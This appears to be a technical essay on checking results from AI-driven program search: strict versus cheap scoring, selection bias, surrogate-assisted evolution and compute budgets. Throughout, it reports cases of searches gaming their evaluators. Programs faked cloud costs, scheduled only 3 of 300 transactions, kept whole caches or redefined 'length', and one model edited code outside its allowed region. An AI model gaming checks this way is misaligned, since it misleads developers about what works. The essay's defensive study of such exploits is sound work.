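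Experts can catch this, but their time is scarce. In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), at least two specialists graded each of 39 AI solutions to ten research problems, for at least 78 reviews in all. Seven problems received at least one solution that needed no more than minor revisions. For one of these seven, three AI systems had adapted the published proof of a similar problem, and according to the graders' report, a human who submitted such a solution would have been accused of plagiarism. Few projects can arrange that many expert reviews. According to *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), sites that collect open problems already hold dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has yet volunteered to check.

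### Why the strict check needs its own code

If the strict check reuses code from the scorer used during search, the same bug can let an exploit pass both. Suppose each misses one flawed candidate in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one flawed candidate in a hundred passes both, but if the shared code makes them miss the same candidates, one in ten does.

Oved and colleagues found an exploit in Cloudcast, a task in which programs plan how to send data between cloud regions at the lowest cost. The simulator calculated the price from network data that came with the program's plan, not from the real network it had been given. A program could therefore deliver all the data and still report a fraction of the true cost. Rerunning the program reproduced the false price exactly, and only comparing the submitted network with the real one revealed the exploit.

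An exploit in the transaction-scheduling task was easier to catch. Programs had to schedule 300 transactions, but one winner scored 5.06 times as well as the best independently sampled program by scheduling only three. The audit caught this by counting the scheduled transactions, which the scorer didn't do. When only complete schedules could win, the ratio fell to 1.02.

Google Cloud recommends running the program twice on the same input, looking for suspiciously short running times, and confirming that the fixed parts of the code are unchanged. These quick tests are worth doing, but none would have caught the Cloudcast exploit, which was repeatable and didn't depend on speed or changes to the fixed code.

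The strict check is safest when someone writes it from the problem statement without looking at the scorer used during search. It should load the original data itself and recompute every quantity the candidate reports. The check also needs testing. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari introduced known faults to confirm that their detectors caught them. They also ran the scoring code in a separate process, so that a candidate could return its decisions but couldn't change the score.

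Reading the code is another independent check because it shows how a program gets its result. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a second AI agent reads each scored program and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. The same step could screen finalists before a more demanding check.

### Kakeya sets in three, four and five dimensions

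Georgiev and colleagues combined several kinds of check in their search for small Kakeya sets. They worked in d-dimensional space modulo a prime p, which has p^d points. They wanted one construction that works for infinitely many primes, so each candidate was a program that could build a set for any given prime. Its score was an average over many large primes.

The first test of a promising construction was the comparison, described earlier, between Deep Think's formula and the sizes on record for several primes. One of the three-dimensional constructions works for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and its size is

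p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8.

For p = 5, the formula gives 31.25 + 21.875 − 0.125 = 53. Counting the points in the published set also gives 53. The space consists of five planes of 25 points each, and the set has 9 points in each of four planes and 17 in the fifth.

This comparison is a real test because Deep Think derived the formula from the construction rather than fitting it to the recorded sizes. A fitted cubic has four adjustable coefficients, so it could match the sizes for any four primes and still be wrong. A flawed proof can still lead to a correct formula, so the mathematicians took a match only as a reason for some confidence. AlphaProof's Lean proof gave them certainty in one three-dimensional case. Formalizing the argument was possible because it was long but fairly elementary, and Lean's mathematical library already contained everything it needed.

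In four dimensions, the best construction has a size of

p⁴/8 + 19p³/32 + 11p²/16,

plus an error that grows like p^(3/2). Deep Think's proof connected the size to elliptic curves, which explains the unusual error term. That connection made the proof too difficult for AlphaProof. It also meant that there was no exact formula to compare with the recorded sizes. The mathematicians lost both automatic checks at once and had to go through the proof by hand.

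They did the same in five dimensions, where the size is p⁵/16 + 47p⁴/128 + 177p³/256 plus an error that grows like p^(5/2). In both cases, the two largest terms match the best earlier construction, so any improvement is in the smaller terms. A closer look showed that, after a change of variables, the four-dimensional set is identical to the earlier construction outside a three-dimensional part of the space, which a formal proof of the set's size wouldn't have revealed.

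### Noisy selection from small datasets

Many searches have no exact check, and even their final test is a noisy average over a limited number of questions. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) measured how this noise affects the design of agent scaffolds in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. The scaffolds answered questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year. Each scaffold answered the 2024 questions three times, giving 90 graded answers, and the winner was then tested on the 2025 questions.

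The three automated methods were two code-evolution systems, ADAS and ShinkaEvolve, and a simple baseline that sampled scaffolds independently from a language model. The accuracy of all three winners fell by more than 10 percent from the 2024 questions to the 2025 questions. The accuracy of a hand-designed scaffold, which asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer, fell by only about 5 percent. Some of the drop probably came from harder questions in 2025, but the automated winners also scored lower than first reported when Gideoni and colleagues retested them on the 2024 questions with ten answers per question.

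Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a scaffold's measured accuracy to 0.5 percentage points would take more than 60 answers per question, over 20 times the usual three. The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so with three answers it is about 2.2 points. The highest-scoring of 50 equally good scaffolds would then appear about 5 points more accurate than it is.

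They propose a two-level evaluation cascade, with a larger evaluation for competitive scaffolds. For that evaluation and for final results, they recommend at least 300 graded answers, or ten for each AIME question, and final results should include a 95 percent confidence interval. To compare two scaffolds A and B with N scores each, they use the probability of improvement,

P(A > B) = (1/N) Σ S(a_i, b_i),

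where S is 1 if A's score is higher, 0 if it is lower, and 1/2 for a tie. For several scaffolds, they introduce the probability of dominance. This takes one score at random from each scaffold's repeated evaluations and asks how often a given scaffold comes out on top, with ties shared.

With the cascade, the independent-sampling baseline picked a better scaffold, which still performed well on the 2025 questions. That scaffold essentially tied with a hand-designed vote over ten answers, with a 49.5 percent probability of improvement. Better selection stopped the search from choosing a poor scaffold, but the search still hadn't found one that beat the vote.

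*LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency* (2026) also found that selecting on separate data helped. Its system rewrites descriptions of logical problems so that a solver can finish them faster. For every search strategy compared, choosing the final version on separate validation problems gave a larger speedup on unseen problems than keeping the fastest version from the search.

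### Estimating the winner's quality

If the strict check is noisy, choosing the best of K finalists repeats the optimizer's curse. Suppose the finalists' true qualities have a standard deviation of s and the strict check's errors have a standard deviation of e, with both normally distributed. It follows from the model that Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use that the winner's strict score is too high by an average of

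κ_K · e² / √(s² + e²).

Here κ_K is the average maximum of K standard normal draws, which is 1.03 for 4 finalists and 1.77 for 16.

For example, suppose 16 finalists each attempt 100 fresh tasks and solve about 70 percent of them. Each score has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. If all 16 are equally good, the winner's score is on average about 8 points too high. If their true success rates vary as much as the errors do, it is still 5.7 points too high. Picking the highest score introduces this bias, even though each finalist's score on fresh tasks is unbiased.

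Hu and Tang measured larger errors in systems that rewrite their own instructions and reuse the same test items throughout. The final score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on unseen items when the systems used 16 test items, and 1 to 5 points above it when they used 256. They also tested GEPA, a widely used prompt optimizer, with 16 validation items. When restarted from its own best program, GEPA appeared to gain 25 points on each of two classification tasks, but the gains on unseen items were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

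The remedy is to set aside some data and use it only once, after choosing the winner. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the original and final instructions on 64 unused items took 128 evaluations, a tenth of a small search's budget. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points.

An error of 5.7 points is still too large to detect a small improvement. When two programs attempt the same n items, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is

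√((d − Δ²)/n),

where d is the share of items on which only one of them succeeds and Δ is the true difference. If d is 10 percent and the true gain is 4 points, 64 items give a standard error of 3.9 points, and 400 items give 1.6.

Data that influences later candidates no longer counts as unused, even if the language model never sees it. *VideoEvolve* (2026) evolves software that helps a model find the right moment in a video. Its validation stage hides individual examples from the language model but returns summary results, which can shape later edits. It therefore treats validation as part of the search and runs the final evaluation separately.

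When data is scarce, a developer can split it repeatedly. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes SIREN, which freezes the shortlist and divides the remaining items into two parts. It uses one part to set each finalist's weight and the other to estimate the finalists' performance. SIREN repeats this over many splits, averages the results, and calculates a confidence interval.

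The averaged result measures the performance of a selection rule, which may differ from that of the single program the developer deploys. In the main experiments, finalists got weights proportional to exp(score), with scores between 0 and 1. A lead of 10 percentage points therefore raised a finalist's weight by only 11 percent, so the estimate was close to the average of the whole shortlist. If the developer will deploy a single winner, testing it on a small untouched dataset is simpler and measures that program's own performance.

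### When every finalist fails

The developer should first run the strict check on a solution known to be good. If the check rejects that too, the problem is in the check or in how it reads the input.

If the check works and its records show that most finalists failed for the same reason, the cheap score has a flaw. The developer can fix it, rescore the saved candidates and choose new finalists without running the search again. After Poudel and colleagues added their gate against policies that discard nothing, they corrected the faulty line in both offending programs and reran the full benchmark. They also discarded the final program of a longer run, from iteration 1,264, as an exploit and instead reported one from iteration 1,073 that the search had already dropped. They acknowledge that one run can't show whether this program was more than a lucky find.

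Sometimes none of the saved candidates are usable. Oved and colleagues had to exclude three runs because every high-scoring program in them used the exploit. A new search then needs a corrected scorer, and perhaps tighter limits on what the model can change. In one failure described by Poudel and colleagues, the model rewrote a function outside the part of the program it was supposed to edit, and the standard prompt did not mention the markers around that part. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), which used program search to improve computer systems, found that exploits were more common and harder to spot when the model could rewrite whole files than when it could make only limited edits.

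If finalists fail for unrelated reasons, genuine candidates may be rare. Fourteen independent failures are still compatible with q as high as 19 percent, so checking more finalists from new groups may be worthwhile. Fifty failures lower that limit to 5.8 percent. After that, improving the cheap score or the search usually makes more sense than checking more finalists.

A finalist that nobody can verify may still contain a useful idea. Georgiev and colleagues also looked for Nikodym sets, in which every point of the space lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. AlphaEvolve's first three-dimensional construction used surfaces so complicated that Deep Think had difficulty analyzing them. The mathematicians replaced these with simpler surfaces, added ideas from probability, and found a construction better than both AlphaEvolve's and the previous record.

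Any second round of selection needs fresh data for the final estimate, because the first round's results have influenced the choice. If no candidate passes, the developer should keep the existing program. The system that rewrites problems for solvers does this automatically, returning the original version unless a new one does better on the validation problems.

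## Feeding strict results back into the search

A strict check at the end of a search can reject exploits only after the search has used up rounds building on them. In the transaction-scheduling runs that Oved and colleagues audited, a program that scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions turned up early, and its false score was so high that further compute added nothing. One rerun of the program at that point would have exposed the exploit and left most of the compute budget for finding genuine programs.

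Developers can't count on closing every loophole beforehand. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes a critique agent that reviewed experiments before they started. The agent was a language model prompted with known exploits. It was effective against common exploits, but new ones still often appeared during runs. For example, one program defined its own list type and changed what "length" meant.

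In the takeover example, exploits made up all the parents by the fourth generation, which suggests that an interim check has to come before then. Suppose the developer strictly checks ten random parents per generation. The chance of catching at least one exploit is about 10 percent in the first generation, 61 percent in the second and nearly 100 percent in the third, when about a quarter of the parents are still genuine. Those 30 checks would take five hours at 10 minutes each.

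### What to do with an interim result

The simplest option is to check each program that takes the lead. Oved and colleagues needed about six reruns per 200 programs, close to the 5.9 record-setters expected if 200 different scores arrived in random order (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/200). For 10,000 candidates the expected number is 9.8, though a search that improves steadily sets more records. In a live search, this rule keeps checks rare only if programs that fail are removed from the population. Otherwise their offspring keep beating the best verified score, and each one that does triggers another check.

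A developer can also replace the cheap scores of checked candidates with strict ones and re-rank the population. If most candidates remain unchecked, this can favor some of them just because nobody has checked them. In the normal-error example used for the optimizer's curse, a candidate with a cheap score of 5.4 has an expected quality of 2.7. If a strict check lowers its score to 2.7, an unchecked candidate with a cheap score of 3 moves ahead of it, despite an expected quality of only 1.5. To prevent this, the developer has to put both kinds of score on the same scale, which in this example means halving the cheap scores of unchecked candidates.

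Removing a failed candidate is easy, but removing all its descendants can throw away good programs. In the takeover example, a fifth of an exploit's offspring lack the flaw. Removing descendants also misses unrelated programs with the same exploit. If a simple test can detect the flaw, the developer should add that test as a gate and run it on the whole population.

Other flaws need judgment. The system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* has an agent review programs, and any program it flags can't become a parent. More capable models produced exploits at higher rates in that work, so the need for such reviews may grow. Experts can also prune the search themselves using the interface in *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026), which lets them compare programs, suggest changes and cut off unproductive lines during the search. A study with 12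 participants found that the interface improved understanding of the search and reduced mental workload, but these results don't show how many exploits experts would catch.

If the cheap score is a fitted surrogate, strict results can serve as new training data. This is standard practice in the older field of surrogate-assisted evolution, where a fitted model replaces most runs of a computationally intensive simulation. Jin (2005) warned in *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* that a search guided only by such a model is very likely to settle on a "false optimum", a peak in the model that the real objective doesn't have. A strict check at the false peak adds a training example where the model's error does the most harm. The new examples, like the surrogate's starting sample, shouldn't all come from the top of the ranking. Refitting can't repair a bug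 in a hand-written scorer, however.

The most cautious option is to let only candidates that pass the strict check become parents. This turns the deferred design into a gate cascade with the strict check as its last gate. A false pass on the cheap score can still waste a strict check, but it is no longer enough to make a candidate a parent. However, the search can no longer take several steps using only cheap scores between strict checks, and a good candidate with a low cheap score may never be strictly checked.

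### Checking individuals or whole generations

Surrogate-assisted evolution has two standard schedules for strict checks. Under individual-based control, some candidates in every generation get the strict check, and the surrogate scores the rest. The developer can select candidates for the strict check at random or by best predicted score. Under generation-based control, the surrogate alone guides several generations, then a whole generation gets the strict check. *A Surrogate-Assisted Controller for Expensive Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a variation that uses the surrogate with a fixed probability instead of at fixed intervals.

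A fixed interval between strict checks is hard to choose because the surrogate's accuracy changes during the search. *Approximate fitness functions*, a patent application by Jin and Sendhoff (2002), describes earlier work that strictly checked the fittest candidate every 50 generations and retrained a neural network on the result. The network still misled the search when the real objective was complicated. Jin and Sendhoff propose comparing predicted and real results near the current population at the end of each cycle, and checking more often if the error is large. *Adaptive Generation-Based Evolution Control for Gaussian Process Surrogate Models* (2017) describes a similar method in which the model's previous error determines how many generations use the model alone. A program search could adjust its interval in the same way by tracking the gap between cheap and strict scores among its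 current parents.

Hanawa, Harada and Miura (2025), in *Impact of Surrogate Model Accuracy on Performance and Model Management Strategy*, tested how the best schedule depends on accuracy. They built an artificial surrogate that compares two candidates by their true values and then reverses the answer with a set probability. On six standard test functions, with 2,000 strict evaluations per run, they compared three schedules:

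- **Individual-based:** strictly check the most promising half of each generation's candidates and let the rest compete on predictions.
- **Generation-based:** run 30 generations on the surrogate alone, then check only the candidate with the best prediction.
- **Pre-selection:** check each offspring that the surrogate expects to beat its parent, and admit it only if it really does.

Hanawa and colleagues recommend the generation-based schedule when the surrogate orders between 57 and 99 percent of pairs correctly. The lower limit is equivalent to a Kendall's tau of only 0.14. They recommend the individual-based schedule when accuracy is below 57 percent, and pre-selection only when the surrogate is perfect. When the surrogate was no better than chance, the generation-based schedule did worse than a search without a surrogate on most functions, while pre-selection did about as well as that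 search.

These results only weakly support running a program search for long stretches without strict checks. The artificial surrogate's errors were random and independent for each comparison, so no candidate could keep an undeserved advantage or pass it on. A program that exploits a flaw in the cheap score keeps its advantage across comparisons and passes it on to its descendants.

Experiments with real surrogates are more relevant here because the surrogates' errors can be systematic. *Efficient Evolutionary Optimization Using Individual-based Evolution Control and Neural Networks* (Gräning, Jin and Sendhoff, 2005) compared four schemes and found pre-selection the most stable. In each generation, pre-selection created 24 offspring, strictly evaluated the 12 with the best predictions, and took all three parents from those 12. The other three schemes created 12 offspring, strictly evaluated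 six, and used predictions for the rest. On one of three test functions, pre-selection beat a search without a surrogate in almost all of 20 runs, while the other schemes' results varied widely. On another function, none of the four was significantly better than the search without a surrogate.

### How Janus works

Janus, which Liu and colleagues motivated with the protein experiment, combines refitting with a strict admission rule. It searches for programs that solve engineering problems, such as charging a battery quickly without damaging it. The strict check is a simulation that scores a candidate and determines whether it is valid.

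Janus first has a language model read the task description and write proxy evaluators, which are programs that predict the strict result. A proxy can contain equations, conditions or a rough simulation, and adjustable parameters. The model's knowledge of physics or networking is meant to make up for a shortage of data. In a preliminary test, Liu and colleagues fitted proxies to 12 network simulations and used them to predict the number of simultaneous senders at which packet loss would begin. The language model's proxy was off by an average of 0.5 steps on the scale of tested sender counts, compared with 2.125 for the best of five conventional models.

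Janus then fits each proxy's parameters to an archive of strict results. The archive has a limited size, so it keeps a mix of the best valid programs, recent ones, cases near the boundary between valid and invalid, and programs with different structures. A list of only recent results would contain many near-copies.

To choose among fitted proxies, Janus gives each proxy e the score

F(e) = λ_R (1 − R_k) + λ_N N_k + λ_ρ ρ.

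R_k is the normalized regret, which measures how far the best program in the proxy's top k falls short of the best in the archive. N_k measures how well the predicted top k matches the true one, with the highest positions counting most. The last term, ρ, measures agreement over the whole ranking. The weights λ favor the first two terms because only candidates near the top of the ranking are likely to get a strict evaluation.

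A proxy may be reliable for one type of program and unreliable for another, so Janus groups the population into regions of similar code. In region r, a proxy's credit is

F(e, r) = (1 − α) F(e) + α g, where α = n / (n + κ).

Here n is the number of candidates in that region that the proxy helped promote to strict evaluation, and g measures how often those candidates were valid and better than the previous best, and by how much. If κ were 5, the regional record would have the same weight as the general score after five results. The proxies with the most credit in a region together score new candidates there.

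Their weighted predictions give three numbers for each candidate x: the predicted quality s, the probability p that it is valid, and the uncertainty σ. The uncertainty reflects both the proxies' past errors and their disagreement about x. Janus then ranks the candidates that pass basic quality and validity thresholds by

a(x) = w_q p s + w_u p σ + w_n η.

The first term favors candidates that are probably both valid and good. The second favors candidates whose quality is uncertain, because a strict result would be informative, but multiplying by p avoids wasting checks on programs that are probably invalid. The third rewards unfamiliar code, whatever its predicted validity, because η is the candidate's distance from the nearest existing region. The following example uses invented numbers and weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

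| Candidate | s | p | σ | η | a(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe refinement | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.510 |
| Promising new approach | 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.516 |
| Probably invalid | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.306 |

The new approach narrowly gets the strict evaluation, although its predicted quality is lower than that of the safe refinement.

Once Janus has chosen a candidate, it discards the predictions and runs the strict evaluation. Only a candidate with a valid strict result can enter the population or become the new best. Between strict evaluations, the language model keeps generating offspring, but only from strictly validated parents. Janus holds these offspring in a separate pool and rescores them when the archive or the set of proxies changes.

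Janus adds every strict result, including failures, to the archive and uses it to update the credit of the proxies whose scores led to the candidate's selection. It also periodically sends an unranked candidate straight to strict evaluation. Otherwise, a good type of program that every proxy scores too low might never be strictly evaluated, and the archive would contain no evidence that those scores were wrong.

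### Results and limits of the evidence

Liu and colleagues compared Janus with a baseline that runs the same kind of program search without proxies and uses its strict evaluations on programs straight from the language model. They ran each method three times on each of five tasks. The table gives the number of strict evaluations needed to reach 99 percent of the baseline's final improvement.

| Task | Baseline | Janus | Saving |
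|---|---|---|---|
| Fast battery charging | 82 | 32 | 61% |
| Managing a network queue | 222 | 100 | 55% |
| Layout that separates two wavelengths of light | 48 | 40 | 17% |
| Controlling a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 | 80% |
| Restocking perishable goods | 29 | 5 | 83% |

The mean saving is 59.1 percent. The two largest percentages come from tasks where the baseline needed fewer than 30 evaluations, so the savings there were only 12 and 24 evaluations. Janus also finished with a larger improvement than the baseline on all five tasks.

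Refitting a surrogate did not always improve the search. Liu and colleagues also tested a Gaussian process, a standard statistical surrogate, fitted to numerical representations of the programs' code. It did worse than the baseline without a surrogate on four of the five tasks. They suggest this is because programs with similar code can behave very differently.

The ablations covered two tasks, with 200 strict evaluations for the network queue and 70 for the light layout. The figures are final improvements over the starting program.

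| Version | Network queue | Light layout |
|---|---|---|
| Full Janus | 6.0% | 656% |
| No evolution of the proxies | 5.2% | 430% |
| One proxy instead of several | 5.1% | 341% |
| Proxies selected by overall rank correlation | 5.8% | 405% |
| No credit updates between refits | 4.9% | 383% |

Selecting proxies by overall rank correlation reduced the final improvement by 3 percent on the queue and 38 percent on the light layout. Averaged over the whole run, the reductions were 13 and 20 percent. This supports choosing a proxy by its accuracy among the top candidates, though the sizes of these reductions are rough because there were so few runs. Full Janus's result on the light layout had a spread of ±119.5 percentage points.

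No ablation removed the admission rule or the unranked evaluations. The baseline also admits only strictly evaluated programs, so the comparison can't show how much the rule protects against exploits. The rule is supported only by reasoning and by the older experiments with pre-selection.

Janus needed fewer strict evaluations than the baseline but used 1.8 to 4.5 times as many language-model tokens per strict evaluation. The choice of model also mattered. With the older Gemini 2.5 Flash on the battery task, Janus finished ahead of the baseline but had a smaller average improvement over the run. The strict checks were also simplified simulations. The light-layout task, for instance, used a two-dimensional simulation, while a realistic three-dimensional one would take about ten hours by the paper's estimate.

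### How repeated use wears out a strict check

The argument against feeding strict results back is that the search can then adapt to the strict check as well. Suppose the strict check consists of 1,000 yes/no questions, and 100 programs answer them by guessing. For each program, the developer learns only whether it got more than half of the questions right. The developer keeps the answers of the programs that did, reverses every answer from the rest, and combines all 100 by majority vote. The combined program is still guessing, but it would get about 60 percent of these 1,000 questions right. Picking the best of the 100 programs would give about 54 percent.

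A search loop doesn't carry out this procedure deliberately, but it does select and combine candidates based on earlier results. The theory of adaptive data analysis puts a limit on the possible damage. If N candidates are fixed in advance and take a test of n independent questions, then with 95 percent probability every score lies within

ε = √(ln(40N) / 2n)

of the candidate's true accuracy. For 100 candidates and 1,000 questions, ε is 6.4 percentage points.

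Each new candidate in a search depends on the previous answers. A sequence of 100 pass/fail answers has 2¹⁰⁰ possible outcomes, and each could lead to different candidates. Using 2¹⁰⁰ for N raises ε to 19 points, which is a worst-case bound. If at most six of the 100 answers are passes, the bound has to cover only about 17 billion possible candidates, and ε falls to 12 points. ε is therefore smaller when the answers are more predictable. Exact scores give the search more information than pass/fail answers, and lists of failed cases usually give it even more.

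*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) uses a counting argument and proposes a reusable holdout, a set of test data that people can query only through a protective algorithm. One version compares a candidate's score on freely available data with its score on the holdout. If the two scores agree within a threshold, the algorithm returns only the score on the free data. Otherwise it returns the holdout score with random noise added. Most queries reveal very little about the holdout.

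A reusable holdout can handle only a limited number of bad hypotheses. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), that number grows with the square of the holdout's size, so doubling the data allows about four times as many. The paper's own method gives only yes/no answers. Both methods protect against overfitting to particular test cases, but not against a flaw that affects every case, such as the Cloudcast simulator's reliance on prices from the program's own plan.

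An exact check doesn't become less reliable with repeated use in this way. A MAX-k-CUT gadget confirmed by exhaustive search is valid no matter how many earlier ones failed, and so is a Lean proof of a correctly stated theorem. But repeated use can still expose a bug in the checker or a mistake in the statement. If a bug lets through one candidate in 100,000, checking 50 finalists will almost certainly not trigger it, but 10,000 strict checks have about a 10 percent chance of triggering it. A search that uses strict results to generate new candidates could then reproduce the exploit in them.

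Noisy or partial checks become less reliable as the search reuses them, even if they take a lot of compute. In Janus, the strict check for the restocking task always uses the same 36 simulated episodes, and the check for the network queue uses six runs with fixed random seeds. The best programs have probably adapted somewhat to those cases, and the reported improvements come from the same checks. This affects the baseline too, so the comparison may still be fair, but the improvements are probably somewhat overstated. Drawing new cases for each strict check would prevent this adaptation, but it would make comparisons between candidates noisier.

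### Keeping a last check out of the search

A developer who feeds strict results back into the search should therefore have two strict checks: an interim one that the search can use as often as the budget allows, and a final one that the developer runs only after choosing the winner. For the restocking task, the final check could use new episodes with different patterns of demand. For battery charging, it could test charging at temperatures between the three used in the search, and then on real cells. If the interim check is exact, the developer can use the final one mainly to test what exactness doesn't cover, such as whether the formal statement matches the original problem.

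The final check should also be hidden from the people running the search, since they can leak its results into the search by rewriting the prompt or adding a gate. If the interim and final checks measure the same quantity on comparable cases, the drop in the winner's score between them gives a rough measure of how much the search has overfit to the interim check. A large drop means the interim check needs new cases before the next run.

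## Dividing the budget between cheap and strict evaluation

Interim and final strict checks use the same budget as generating and scoring candidates, so a developer must decide how to divide it. In the running example, strictly checking 50 finalists already takes longer than computing cheap scores for all 10,000 candidates.

### What each design costs

Let g be the cost of generating a candidate, c the cost of its cheap score and s the cost of a strict check. A deferred strict check on K finalists from N candidates costs

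N(g + c) + K·s.

A gate cascade with three tests costs

N(g + c₁ + p₁c₂ + p₁p₂c₃),

where p₁ is the share of candidates that pass the first test, and p₂ is the share of those survivors that pass the second.

The running example has so far left out the generation time, g. In the search for cache-eviction policies, Poudel and colleagues needed about 30 seconds of model time per candidate. At that rate, generating 10,000 candidates takes 83 machine-hours, so the two-stage search takes 97 hours instead of 13.9, and strictly checking every candidate takes 1,750 hours instead of 1,667. The two-stage search is then 18 times faster, not 120, and would be only 21 times faster even if its evaluations took no time.

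Under the normal-error model used for the optimizer's curse, the 13.9 hours of evaluation are enough to strictly check 83 randomly chosen candidates, the best of which averages 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. Using the same time to compute the cheap score for all 10,000 candidates and strictly check the top 50 raises that average to about 3.7, close to the 3.85 of the best candidate overall. This assumes that the strict check is exact and that the cheap score has no exploits.

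### When a gate pays for itself

A gate has to save more than it costs, including the cost of the good candidates it loses. Suppose a gate costs c per candidate and passes a share p, and every candidate that continues costs a further D. The gate wrongly rejects a share h of the good candidates, so the search has to generate 1/(1 − h) times as many to end up with the same number. The gate pays if

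(g + c + pD) / (1 − h) < g + D,

which simplifies to

c + h(g + D) < (1 − p)D.

The left side is the budget used to run the gate and replace good candidates it wrongly rejects, and the right side is the budget the gate saves on later evaluation.

In the running example, a gate that takes 2 seconds and passes the top fifth of candidates to a 10-minute check avoids an average of 480 seconds of checking per candidate. If generating candidates takes no time, the gate is worth using as long as it loses fewer than 80 percent of the good ones, which is the share it would lose by passing a fifth of the candidates at random. If each candidate takes an hour to generate, the limit falls to 11 percent, because losing a good candidate also wastes the hour spent generating it.

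Gates are also more likely to lose a result that needs more steps. The earlier 15-step result survived its gates 21 percent of the time, so it would need almost five attempts on average. If each attempt used about a fifth of the budget of an ungated search, gating would save almost nothing unless the model proposed the lost steps again.

When two gates can run in either order and their results are independent, the gate that uses less of the budget per rejection should go first. This amount is c/(1 − p), where c is the budget the gate uses per candidate and p is the probability that a candidate passes.

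### Interim checks and lost runs

Strictly checking ten parents in each of 40 generations would add 400 checks, or about 67 machine-hours. The running example would then take about 81 hours, excluding the time to generate candidates. That is still about a twentieth of the time needed to strictly check everything.

The value of the interim checks depends on how much time is wasted when an exploit ruins a run. If generation takes no time, a lost run wastes 13.9 hours, and the 400 checks take as long as almost five lost runs. With 30 seconds of generation per candidate, a lost run wastes 97 hours, and the checks save time if more than about two runs in three would otherwise be lost. The 30 early checks from the takeover example take only five hours, so at the same generation speed they save time if more than about one run in 20 would otherwise be lost.

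Poudel and colleagues lost more than that. Two of their four 500-iteration runs produced policies that kept the whole cache, and a longer run that ended in the same kind of exploit took about three weeks. Counting the items kept by each new top-scoring policy would have exposed all three exploits with almost no extra computation. Machine-hours also understate the loss when there is a deadline. Two parallel searches stalled before saving any results, and the team had no time to restart them.

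### Successive halving

Successive halving uses little compute on weak candidates without relying on a fixed score threshold. It gives every candidate a small test, keeps the better ones, gives those a larger test, and repeats until one remains. In the textbook version, each round drops half of the candidates and doubles the size of the test, so every round uses the same amount of compute.

Luo and colleagues use a four-round version to choose the final agent scaffold after a search. With 80 scaffolds, 300 tasks and no earlier results available, it works as follows.

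| Round | Scaffolds | Tasks completed by each | New task runs | Scaffolds kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 30 | 2,400 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 60 | 900 | 15 |
| 3 | 15 | 120 | 900 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 300 | 1,440 | 1 |

Surviving scaffolds run only the new tasks because their earlier results still count. The total is 5,640 runs, or 23.5 percent of the 24,000 needed to test every scaffold on every task.

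The method assumes that early scores are accurate enough for the eventual winner to survive each cut. When a larger test only adds more tasks of the same kind, the main risk is noise. If a scaffold solves 70 percent of tasks, its score has a standard error of 8.4 percentage points on 30 tasks and 4.2 points on 120. The first cut can tolerate this noise because the best scaffold only has to finish in the top 30 of 80.

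When a larger test means longer training, successive halving can drop the better candidate even without noise, because some candidates improve slowly. Suppose one learning algorithm scores 60 early on and levels off at 70, while another starts at 20 and eventually reaches 95. Successive halving would drop the second after the early test. Hyperband reduces this risk by running several brackets, including some that start with fewer candidates and longer tests.

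### Mixing tests of different accuracy

Multi-fidelity optimization methods combine versions of an evaluation that take little compute with versions that take more. Some use a fixed sequence of evaluation levels, while others choose both the next candidate and the level at which to test it.

*RLDISCOVER*, the search for reinforcement-learning algorithms, evaluates candidates at three levels. The first trains a candidate once for 50,000 steps, the second trains it twice for 200,000, and the third trains it three times for a million. The first level uses one sixtieth of the training steps of the third. After each round, the system promotes the best new candidate, along with any others that beat the current second-level leader's first-level score. At the end, it runs the full evaluation on the top five.

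Comparing scores from different levels can lead to a worse choice of finalists. Luo and colleagues replayed 24 recorded searches as if most candidates had run only 60 of the 300 tasks, chosen because scaffolds' results on them varied most. Raw averages on those tasks ranked candidates about as well overall as estimates adjusted to the full set, with Spearman correlations of 0.865 and 0.862. But the search also contained ten candidates tested on all 300 tasks, whose raw averages were not comparable with the 60-task averages. The ten candidates with the highest raw scores fell short of the true top ten by 0.0102 on average, compared with 0.0043 for the ten with the highest adjusted scores.

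With the same budget, the choice of tasks also affected how accurately the adjusted scores ranked closely matched candidates. The scores put 73 percent of these pairs in the right order when all candidates ran the same informative tasks, compared with 63 percent when each candidate ran its own random selection.

Even the strictest evaluation can be noisy. In *RLDISCOVER*, one program earned returns of 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 in three full training runs on the same robotics task. A search that runs each level of evaluation only once could keep or discard such a program by chance.

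### Published savings and what they count

Poudel and colleagues report that their cascade gave about an eightfold compute saving over a "hypothetical full-evaluation strategy". They don't show the calculation, but about 12 percent of candidates survived, and the figure is close to 1/0.12. That ratio would count only the later evaluations avoided and ignore the compute used by the gate itself.

The paper's stage times allow a rough check of the saving. Generation took about 30 seconds, the first benchmark test 60 to 90, and the second 300 to 450. With the midpoints of these ranges and a 12 percent pass rate on the first test, a candidate takes 150 seconds on average. If every candidate went straight to the second test, the average would be 405 seconds, or 2.7 times as long. Elsewhere, the paper gives the first test's pass rate as 30 to 40 percent, which would reduce the factor to about 1.7.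 The saving would be larger if "full evaluation" meant the whole benchmark.

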